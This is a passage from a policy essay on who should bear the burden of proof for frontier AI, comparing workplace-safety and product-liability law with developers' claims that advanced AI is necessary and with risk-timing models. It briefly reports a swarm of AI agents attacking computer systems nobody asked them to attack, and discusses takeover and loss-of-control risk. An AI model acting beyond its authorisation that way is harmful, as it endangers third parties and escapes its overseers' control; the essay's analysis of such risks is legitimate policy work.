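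The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 as it stood. It reasoned that employers choose to run a business that creates risks and know, or ought to know, what precautions are possible. They could therefore prove the facts more easily than a prosecutor could disprove them, especially where an industrial process was complicated. The judges also noted that the offence was regulatory and that the defendant did not face prison.

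Parliament soon removed that last reason by passing the Health and Safety (Offences) Act 2008, which made prison a possible sentence for most of these offences. The burden of proof stayed the same. In *R v Chargot* (2008), which followed a fatal accident with a dumper truck, the House of Lords confirmed that prosecutors need only prove that the employer failed to ensure safety, and the employer must then justify itself. The argument about knowledge does not depend on the sentence, but a mistake is much worse for the defendant when it can lead to prison.

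Conviction rates are a poor measure of how often employers meet the burden. The Health and Safety Executive, which brings many of these cases, usually wins more than nine in ten, but many defendants plead guilty and never test section 40 in front of a jury. The burden also differs from the one in REACH because employers do not apply for permission. They decide which precautions are enough, and may have to defend that decision only after someone is hurt or an inspector visits.

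### When the injured person must find the safer design

American product liability law often puts the burden of proof on the injured person instead. In many states, someone who sues over a badly designed product must show that the maker could have designed it better. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, adopted this rule in section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998. Under that section, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The Restatement is not law, but many courts follow it, and a Texas statute has a similar requirement.

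The plaintiff does not have to build a prototype. A qualified expert can testify that the safer design was feasible at the time of sale, and a safer product already on the market is good evidence. But the plaintiff still carries both burdens, so the maker pays nothing if the evidence is evenly balanced. The plaintiff also needs an expert who can reconstruct choices that the maker's engineers made years before.

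California took a different course in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was hurt on a building site while operating a high-lift loader, a machine that raises heavy loads on a long arm. The load shifted, he jumped off, and falling timber struck him. His experts said the machine should have had safety features such as stabilising outriggers. The maker's experts replied that it was safe if workers used it on level ground, and the jury found for the maker.

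The California Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had misstated the law. It held that a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, the plaintiff can prove only that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what drawbacks it would have had. The court expressly shifted the burden of persuasion, not just the burden of production, reasoning that the maker holds most of the evidence about feasibility and cost.

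The Court of Appeal gave much the same reason in *Davies*, and Spece gives it for putting the burden on the state. The argument for the Restatement's rule is that a plaintiff can pick one safer design and defend it, while nobody can disprove every design an engineer might imagine. *Barker* partly avoids this problem because the maker only has to show that the benefits of the design it sold outweigh the risks, not rule out every safer design. But a jury that knows how someone was hurt may decide in hindsight that almost any missing safeguard was worth its cost, and this hurts makers most when they bear the burden of proof.

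Judges have begun to apply these rules to AI. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs an app where users talk to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss her design-defect claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about design choices, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas the characters expressed. The ruling did not establish that the app was defective, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether it was.

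Garcia might not have needed to prove that a safer chatbot was possible. In the asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court declined to require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design, although either side may offer evidence of one. Under the Texas statute, a parent with the same design-defect claim would have to prove that a safer alternative design existed.

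## What AI developers say makes advanced AI necessary

None of these laws requires a frontier developer to prove that safer paths would fail. Developers still argue that their work is necessary, mostly in public essays. Two such essays appeared within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that "it is imperative to continue building smarter AI".

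Much of what developers write supports only the weaker claim that AI is useful. An ambulance is useful for getting a patient to hospital, but it is necessary only if a taxi would be too slow. A developer who claims that AI is necessary therefore has to specify a goal, a period of time and a safer path that could not reach the goal in that time, and give some evidence that the safer path would fail. Developers make four such claims but seldom provide all of this. They say that the world needs advanced AI to counter other dangers, that rivals will build it anyway, that safety researchers need the most capable models to study, and that people will die if it is delayed.

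The companies have changed their position on speed. In 2023 OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that society neither could nor should stop development forever, but that leading developers might one day have to limit their growth in computing power. In September 2026 Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". That month OpenAI's chief scientist said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

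Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Slower development is one of the safer paths, so Amodei has accepted part of what his critics wanted. They still disagree about pausing development or stopping it entirely.

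### Advanced AI against other dangers

In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years". His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Both examples are good evidence that faster medical progress saves lives, but neither advance depended on the kind of AI he wants to build, since it does not exist yet.

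In November Amodei added that he joined the field in 2014 because he expected AI to become "the most effective way to accelerate" biomedical research. This is closer to a necessity claim than it looks, because a measure that really is the most effective passes Spece's version of the least-restrictive-alternative test. But he was comparing AI with other ways of doing biology, and one of the safer alternatives is also AI. Even if AI beats every other method, a specialised program for designing drugs might do as well as a far more capable general-purpose model.

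He makes a weaker claim about security, that advanced systems are likely to be "among our best tools" against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This could be true even if another tool were just as good and less dangerous.

OpenAI bases its case on what AI already does. Altman and Brockman write that it speeds up scientific discovery, helps people find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. These are reasons to keep using existing models, and they make it plausible that smarter ones would help more. But people would keep all of these benefits if OpenAI stopped at today's level, so to show that smarter models are necessary, the company would have to identify something important that today's models cannot do. In an earlier essay, *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Altman predicted that faster science and higher productivity would bring "enormous"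 gains in quality of life, but he did not say that AI was the only way to get them.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, came closer to claiming necessity in a 2025 interview. He argued that problems such as climate change and disease call for a huge improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and he thought the first unlikely. Hassabis at least named an alternative and explained why he expected it to fail. But his argument covers technology in general, including specialised programs such as his own company's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

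Whether a safer alternative would work depends on the deadline as much as the goal. Few safer alternatives could cure most major diseases by 2036, the end of Amodei's range, but many more might do it by 2060. Anyone who insists on the earlier date has to justify it, and the obvious reason is that people will die in the meantime, which makes the first claim depend on the fourth. When developers offer advanced AI as a defence against other people's AI, the first claim depends on the second, because the defence is unnecessary if nobody else builds dangerous AI.

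### Rivals who will build it anyway

Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safe.

None of these reasons shows that an agreed pause is infeasible. If only American companies paused, an authoritarian state might well get ahead, but an agreement that China signed and kept would prevent that too. To rule out such an agreement, Amodei would have to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. He could borrow an argument from the WTO's gambling case, in which the Appellate Body held that talks with an uncertain outcome were not a real alternative to a ban. Yet his own plan includes talks with China, along with export controls. Mowshowitz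 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also sees other ways to restrain China and thinks the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore uses the rivalry to argue against stopping without claiming that it requires going as fast as possible.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out the alternative that Amodei most needs to defeat. Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years,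 far longer than the American lead, so slowing down at home would not be enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds that countries might want a moratorium out of self-interest.

Amodei's second goal is to raise safety standards across the industry. He calls this the "Race to the Top," in which a company shows that careful practices can succeed commercially and its competitors copy them. He says the term does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His main evidence comes from recruitment. He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

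That is Amodei's account of his own company, and interest falls short of adoption. He also compares Anthropic only with an industry that lacks it. Even if Anthropic's presence is better than its absence, a version of the company that stayed just behind the leaders might do even better. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method "still works to some extent" for a company that is not in the lead, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His argument therefore supports having a careful company near the front more strongly than having one in the lead.

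Even if every company would prefer to stop, each can truthfully argue that the others would carry on. The usual answer is coordination, and Amodei now wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He notes that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support. But if governments can help companies slow down together, a company can no longer treat its rivals' behaviour as fixed and use it to justify going ahead.

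Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the claim of inevitability, writing that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This conflict of interest is a good reason to ask for outside evidence, though it does not make the claim false.

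OpenAI's leaders view competition more favorably. They write that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. If the goal is to prevent a concentration of power, one well-guarded international project would be a poor substitute for several companies, even if it were safer in other ways. But the same companies could compete more slowly and still serve that goal.

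### Models that researchers need to study

Anthropic's 2023 *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that safety researchers had to work on the most capable models, because the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. This was a reason for a safety-focused company to build such models itself. Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or engage in significant deception. He writes that studying their risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

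Today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. In 2023 the research argument supported building stronger models, but on his account it now supports spending more time on existing ones. He does not want to halt training, so he would need another reason to build the next model during that time.

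One possible reason for building stronger models is that findings from today's models will not apply to them. The bacteria comparison makes this plausible because it assumes that weak systems can teach researchers little about strong ones. But a developer could make the same argument before every new model. To claim necessity, the developer would have to say which problem researchers cannot study now, and why the next model would let them study it before it became too dangerous.

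Researchers can also get access to a model without building one. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, "employee-like access" so they can check its safety practices and help assess its models. The need for research might therefore show that somebody has to build advanced models, but it could not show that several competing companies must.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the research claim its most precise form. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists but before its makers release it widely. He doesn't define AGI exactly, but the term usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom divides what follows into four phases:

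1. For some weeks or months, safety improves very fast.
2. For about a year it continues to improve fast, but less so.
3. For several years it improves only about as fast as before AGI.
4. After that, progress is very slow.

Bostrom assumes these phases without measurements to support them, since no AGI existed to study. If he is right, the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI, when each month of work makes the biggest difference. The safer alternative he has to rule out is an earlier pause, which would look much better if AGI could escape or cause harm before anyone released it.

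A late pause must also fit within the developer's lead over its rivals. In one scenario from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), researchers would need 35.5 months to bring the danger below an acceptable level, but the lead would give them only 12.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom argues that a world without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is not a safe baseline, because 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to an operation that may kill a patient who will certainly die without it.

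Developers rarely quantify the harm from delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. At Bostrom's rate, about seven million people die in six weeks. But the delay would cause that many deaths only if it postponed cures by the full six weeks and those cures would have prevented all of those deaths.

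Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

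"Never" is an easy alternative to defeat, so Bostrom goes on to ask how long to wait. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, so that after *t* years the risk is *p*e^(−*rt*). Let *m*₀ be today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Expected lifespan is then greatest at

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

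or at once if the formula gives zero or less. Put roughly, people should wait as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds to their risk of dying of something else first. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the results for many combinations, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
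|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8.1 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 6.8 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

If the risk that launching advanced AI kills everyone starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the recommended wait in Bostrom's model is 9.4 years. By then, about a fifth of the people alive today would have died, and the launch would still have a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone else. That risk is acceptable in the model because a successful launch could give people 1,400 years of life instead of a normal lifespan.

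When safety work is slow, the best time to launch depends heavily on how people value the distant future. If a 50 per cent risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people discount future years by 3 per cent annually, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after AGI would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once, and if people value each extra year of life somewhat less than the one before, it is best to wait 4.4 years. When the same risk falls by half each year, the best delay in all four versions is between three and four years. Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually modest is therefore most secure if safety research progresses quickly.

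With the four phases included, the best choice in the model is often to pause for some months or a few years after AGI arrives. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He writes that a pause could also backfire if development moved to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes, if computer hardware kept improving and made the eventual jump more dangerous, or if a temporary ban became permanent. He considers such failures quite plausible but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

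To show necessity, the argument has to rule out other ways of extending life. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-ageing treatment, perhaps one found with less advanced AI, could make a much longer delay worthwhile. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years. He doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new medicines need long trials and take time to reach people. But treatments invented by a superintelligence would presumably need trials too, and in his model the death rate falls as soon as the launch succeeds. He could reply that a superintelligence would find better treatments and faster ways to test them. That may be true, but a showing of necessity would have to establish that advantage over specialised systems.

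The case against waiting also depends heavily on the choice of goal. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, as his title indicates, and leaves future generations for later work. He notes, however, that his own 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. Waiting a few decades would seriously set back efforts to lengthen the lives of people alive now, but would take very little away from a long future for humanity.

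In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this restriction because people alive today can care about future generations, and the model leaves out that preference. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance of living to 1,000. His main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population, but not unanimity, because requiring that would amount to a ban.

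This objection doesn't affect Bostrom's arithmetic, but it weakens the comparison with surgery, because a developer, unlike a patient, would be deciding whether to risk everyone's life. The same problem appears in a footnote where Bostrom allows *x* to mean the share of people a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would be acceptable under his simplest model if the survivors could then expect to live 1,400 years. Many people who would accept a risky operation for themselves would surely refuse such a launch.

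Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2026).

### What developers offer to prove

Both companies now say that developers should have to prove something before they build more capable systems. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's essay, quotes Altman and Brockman as writing that crossing each new capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". They also want limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these could loosen over time. Downes thinks this amounts to no limits.

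Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on the speed of development. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Under these proposals, developers would have to show that their AI is safe but would not have to prove anything about alternatives, as is the case under REACH when a company has the risk under control. If developers also had to show necessity, they would have to address a different set of alternatives for each claim.

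| Claim | Goal and period | Alternatives it has to defeat | Evidence the speakers offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world needs advanced AI against other dangers | Cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years; defend against harmful AI, with no date given | Specialised systems; wider use of today's models; research without AI | Past medical progress and the benefits of current models |
| Rivals will build it anyway | Keep authoritarian states from building it first, and raise industry standards, while the race lasts | An agreed pause; a joint slowdown; export controls; a careful company just behind the leaders | Rivalry with authoritarian states; Amodei's account of recruitment |
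| Safety research needs the most capable models | Make AI safe before it reaches critical capabilities, perhaps with an extra year or two | More work on existing models; outside access to one company's models; a pause before AGI | The weakness of models in 2023; Bostrom's assumed windfall |
| Delay costs lives | Lengthen the lives of people alive today, over the coming decades | Anti-ageing treatments from other research; a longer wait for safer AI | Daily deaths, and models that assume a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success |

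## Whether AI developers should carry the burden

The evidence for the developers' four claims is mostly thin, and some of it will stay thin because nobody can observe the next ten years both with and without advanced AI. If someone has to decide anyway, the burden of persuasion may determine the outcome, so there should be a good reason for placing it on one side. *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), by the law professor Lawrence Solum, distinguishes decisions under "risk" from decisions under "ignorance". Under risk, a decision-maker can estimate how likely each answer is and place the burden where it will do the most good over many cases. If there is no basis for an estimate, the decision is made under ignorance, and the choice of who bears the burden has to be justified by fairness or by the incentives it creates.

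To illustrate ignorance, Solum describes a widget maker whose secretary shreds old files under a routine policy a few days before a rival sues. Nobody can tell what the files would have shown. A court may still presume that they would have hurt the company's case, either to discourage shredding or because the company's conduct caused the court's ignorance.

Both kinds of reason appear in the laws described so far, and they don't all apply to AI developers with the same force.

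### The cost of a mistake

In *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012) use everyday cases to argue that, in practical decisions, one side needs more evidence than the other only when one of the two possible mistakes would be worse. Fumagalli asked for the same kind of asymmetry in health policy. For example, a man who wants to clean his brother's gutters may not know whether his brother's ladder is safe. He needs good evidence that it is safe before climbing it, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that it is unsafe. A driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road needs no stronger evidence for going left than for going right, because a wrong turn would be equally bad either way. People who fear an AI takeover think developers are in the man's position, while someone who thinks mainly of patients waiting for cures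 may think they are in the driver's.

A short calculation turns the idea into a rule. Let *q* be the probability that no safer path works. Let *L*₁ be the loss from taking the risky path when a safer one would have worked, and *L*₂ the loss from holding back when none would. Going ahead is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L*₁. Holding back is a mistake with probability *q*, so its expected loss is *qL*₂. Going ahead is the better choice when *qL*₂ is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*₁, which means when

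*q* > *L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

| Ratio of *L*₁ to *L*₂ | Go ahead only if *q* is above | Decision if *q* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 90% | Hold back |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | Go ahead |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | Go ahead |

The first row amounts to a heavy burden on the developer, and the second to an ordinary civil standard. In the third row the critics carry the burden, because they can stop the developer only by showing that a safer path is more than 90 per cent likely to work. Solum explains the criminal standard in the same way. If convicting one innocent person is as bad as letting ten guilty ones go free, then under the formula a jury should convict only when it is more than 91 per cent sure.

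*L*₂ is easy to overstate, because the risky path can still do harm when nothing else works. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 units, the risky path has an expected harm of 10, and a safer path would do no harm. If a safer path would have worked, taking the risky one does 10 units of avoidable harm. If none would have worked, holding back loses 90, the value of the goal minus the expected harm. The developer is then justified in taking the risky path if *q* is above 10 per cent. If the expected harm is 90 instead, *q* has to be above 90 per cent. If it is more than 100, the developer should hold back even if it is certain that no safer path would work.

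A developer with better evidence that its system is safe therefore needs to prove less about alternatives, but no proof of necessity can justify a system that is dangerous enough. REACH takes roughly this approach, since a company that adequately controls the risk may ignore substitutes.

None of this settles who should carry the burden until people agree on the losses, and they are far from agreeing. Suppose the risky path adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills all eight billion people, or 80 million expected deaths. Holding back means trying a safer path for a year and returning to the risky one if it fails. At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths. The developer should then go ahead only if *q* is above about 56 per cent. That threshold falls to 11 per cent if the added risk is a tenth of a point and rises to 93 per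 cent if it is ten points.

Counting future generations changes the result much more. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could still live on Earth. At that number, one percentage point of added risk pushes the threshold above 99.9999 per cent. Häggström now considers such calculations an impractical detour, since people alive today have reason enough to worry.

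"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that no one can fill in the numbers. An insurer can look at past car accidents and a poker player can work out the odds, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If the essay is right, the dispute falls into Solum's category of ignorance. Someone who believes that *L*₁ exceeds *L*₂ on every plausible estimate could still use the formula without exact figures. But that comparison is a large part of what the two sides disagree about, so the choice of who bears the burden has to rest more on the other reasons.

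### What developers know

In 1995 New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen its case against French nuclear tests. Judge Christopher Weeramantry, dissenting, argued that it makes sense to reverse the burden of proof when a country threatens irreversible damage, because that country may hold most of the information about the danger. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the law professors Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) extend his argument to AI. They write that it is logical for developers to carry the burden because developers ought to understand the threat from their products fully before selling them.

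The argument that the party with the evidence should carry the burden applies well to AI safety. A frontier developer has the training records, test results and incident logs, and outsiders see mostly what it chooses to show them. *Schaffer v. Weast* suggests that the argument is weaker when the other side can get the evidence. METR's staff may be able to get it at Anthropic, but most of the public cannot.

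The argument that the burden should fall on whoever has the facts works less well for necessity, because many of the facts are outside the company. A firm that makes specialised drug-design software may know better than OpenAI how far such software could go with more money. Governments know more than either about whether China would sign an agreement and keep it. A frontier developer knows how large its own lead is, what it would lose from a delay, and which tasks its general-purpose model performs better than its narrow tools. That is a good reason to make it produce those facts, but a weaker reason to rule against it whenever nobody can tell what a foreign government intends.

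Aijaz and colleagues distinguish the duty to have evidence from the duty to provide it, a distinction that matters for companies with trade secrets. A developer might have good reasons, which it keeps private, to think that nothing milder would work. It would then be acting reasonably given what it knows, but the people exposed to the risk would have no way of knowing that.

### Risk without consent

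Häggström imagines a taxi driver taking a family across a canal when the bridge begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asked, whereas Sam Altman has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking. He places the burden on developers to show convincingly, before they release a model, that the risk is small.

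Häggström asks for collective consent rather than the consent of every individual, as he does in his reply to Bostrom. He would accept democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, but he sees nothing like that today.

A person who puts others in danger normally owes them an explanation, while the people endangered don't have to explain why they were in the way. Of the reasons for putting the burden on developers, this one depends least on disputed forecasts. British courts gave a similar reason for section 40, since employers choose to run the businesses that create the risks. A developer can answer that holding back also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients who die before a cure arrives. But a company that endangers its neighbours wrongs them, while one that drops a promising drug doesn't usually wrong the patients it might have saved.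 The developer's argument is stronger against a regulator, because forbidding someone else to develop the drug is closer to causing harm than not developing it.

By Häggström's account, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI development leads to human extinction, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save it. His consent to that risk depends on a claim of necessity. If specialised systems could remove the other threats, there would be no reason to accept a 2 per cent risk, or even a 1 per cent risk. Häggström adds that such a limit is dangerous if developers apply it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

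### The incentive to look for something safer

A company that is allowed to sell its product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to study it closely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes this point to Arcuri, who would divide the burden of proof. Opponents of an activity would have to offer at least some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents would have to provide certain information to get it approved.

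Precautionary principles hold, roughly, that uncertainty about a serious danger doesn't justify ignoring it. Most versions don't cover alternatives. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is an exception. It puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity and calls for an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action". This is closer to requiring proof of necessity than most proposals for AI are, though the statement doesn't specify that the proponent must rule the alternatives out.

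Frontier developers have little commercial reason to discover that a cheap, narrow program would do as well as their general-purpose models. If they had to show necessity before going ahead, they would have to pay for the comparison, but they would also want it to favour their own models. When DCC told the European Commission that paint makers needed its lead pigments, rival producers were the ones who described the substitutes. Requiring AI developers to show necessity would probably work best if makers of specialised systems could also submit evidence, since they would gain from showing that their products were good enough.

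### Proposals to shift the burden

Campaigners and researchers have wanted AI developers to bear a burden of proof for several years, but nearly all of them have asked only for proof of safety. An early example is *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil first released in 2023 for the British government's AI Safety Summit. It criticizes "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and take precautions if they find any. The paper objects that these policies require auditors to show that a model is dangerous, while other high-risk industries require the company to show that its plans are safe. It proposes that governments demand that kind of evidence for training runs above a certain amount of computing power, and ban still larger runs everywhere except in one international institution.

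*Taking control* does rely on a claim about alternatives. It describes most AI research with practical uses, such as cancer detection, as not aimed at building ever larger systems, so a cap would not affect that research. If that is right, people could get much of what they want from AI in a safer way. But Miotti offers this as a reason for the cap and doesn't ask developers to disprove it.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe the safety showing in more detail in *Affirmative safety*. Regulators would name the kinds of risk and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to prove that its risks stayed below those limits. As examples, the paper suggests limits of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for a widespread loss of control, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock. Its model is nuclear power, where applicants must show that a reactor design would suffer core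 damage less than once in 10,000 years. The evidence could come from an AI model's behaviour, internal workings or training, along with facts about the company's security and emergency plans.

Those limits are strict. Christiano's "coin flip" estimate of the chance of a takeover, if development goes on as fast as possible, is 50,000 times the suggested limit for loss of control. But a developer that met the limit could build its model even if a much safer program would do the same job.

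Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also favour affirmative safety. They recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of caution. They would measure how much a model adds to a risk by comparing it with a suitable base case. Proving necessity would also require a baseline, but it would be used to test whether a gentler method would bring the same benefit.

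Druzin and colleagues go further in one respect, arguing that international law already obliges governments to guard against extinction from AI. But they admit that there is not enough international support for reading the precautionary principle as reversing the burden of proof. The International Court of Justice declined to read it that way in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. The judges held that a precautionary approach might be relevant to the treaty in question, but that this did not shift the burden. One narrower precedent is a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report studies showing that dumping would be harmless. *Reversing the burden of proof to give effect to the precautionary principle* (2011) argues that international courts may have the power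 to reverse the burden themselves, for the sake of fairness and human health.

### What the law requires in December 2026

New York has some of the strictest AI rules in the United States. From January 2027, companies that make AI models and have revenue above $500 million must follow protocols to stop users from creating biological weapons or autonomous hacking tools, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. They must also audit these efforts every year and report incidents promptly. The revenue threshold comes from amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nineteen States Pass AI Laws 2026* (2026).

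Neither California's frontier AI law nor the European Union's AI Act makes developers prove that a safer alternative would fail. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have made developers assess whether a model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it. A year later he signed a milder law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to the level of risk and bans some systems.

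Elsewhere in the United States, the test protects computing from the government. Montana's governor signed a "Right to Compute Act" in April 2025. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), state restrictions on people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes this as strict scrutiny. The advocacy group ALEC Action praises a similar bill in *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* because it "flips that burden onto the government".

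The New Hampshire bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). An Ohio version goes further than Montana's. As a House committee reported it, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* counts an interest as compelling only if the state cannot protect it without burdening lawful computing. The necessity test would be part of the definition of a compelling interest, so a state that failed the test would not have one.

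State legislatures have also shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). It suggests that federal efforts to override state AI laws helped to cause the shift. President Trump's executive order had listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that the federal government should leave to the states.

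### Citizens, companies and the state

Many lawyers would immediately object that citing constitutional cases to put the burden on a developer gets those cases backwards, and Montana's act gives that objection legal form. The government carries the burden in constitutional cases because it can fine and imprison people, and OpenAI can do neither. When OpenAI faces a regulator, it is in the position of the web publishers who fought COPA, not of the Justice Department.

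This is correct as a point about constitutional law, and supporters of a developer's burden would do better to rely on REACH and section 40 than on those cases. Both put comparable burdens on companies because of what companies know and the risks they create. But they deal with established dangers. Nobody at the pigment hearings doubted that lead is poisonous, and roofers do fall through skylights, whereas experts still disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Before copying REACH, a legislature would need a reason to classify frontier AI as dangerous.

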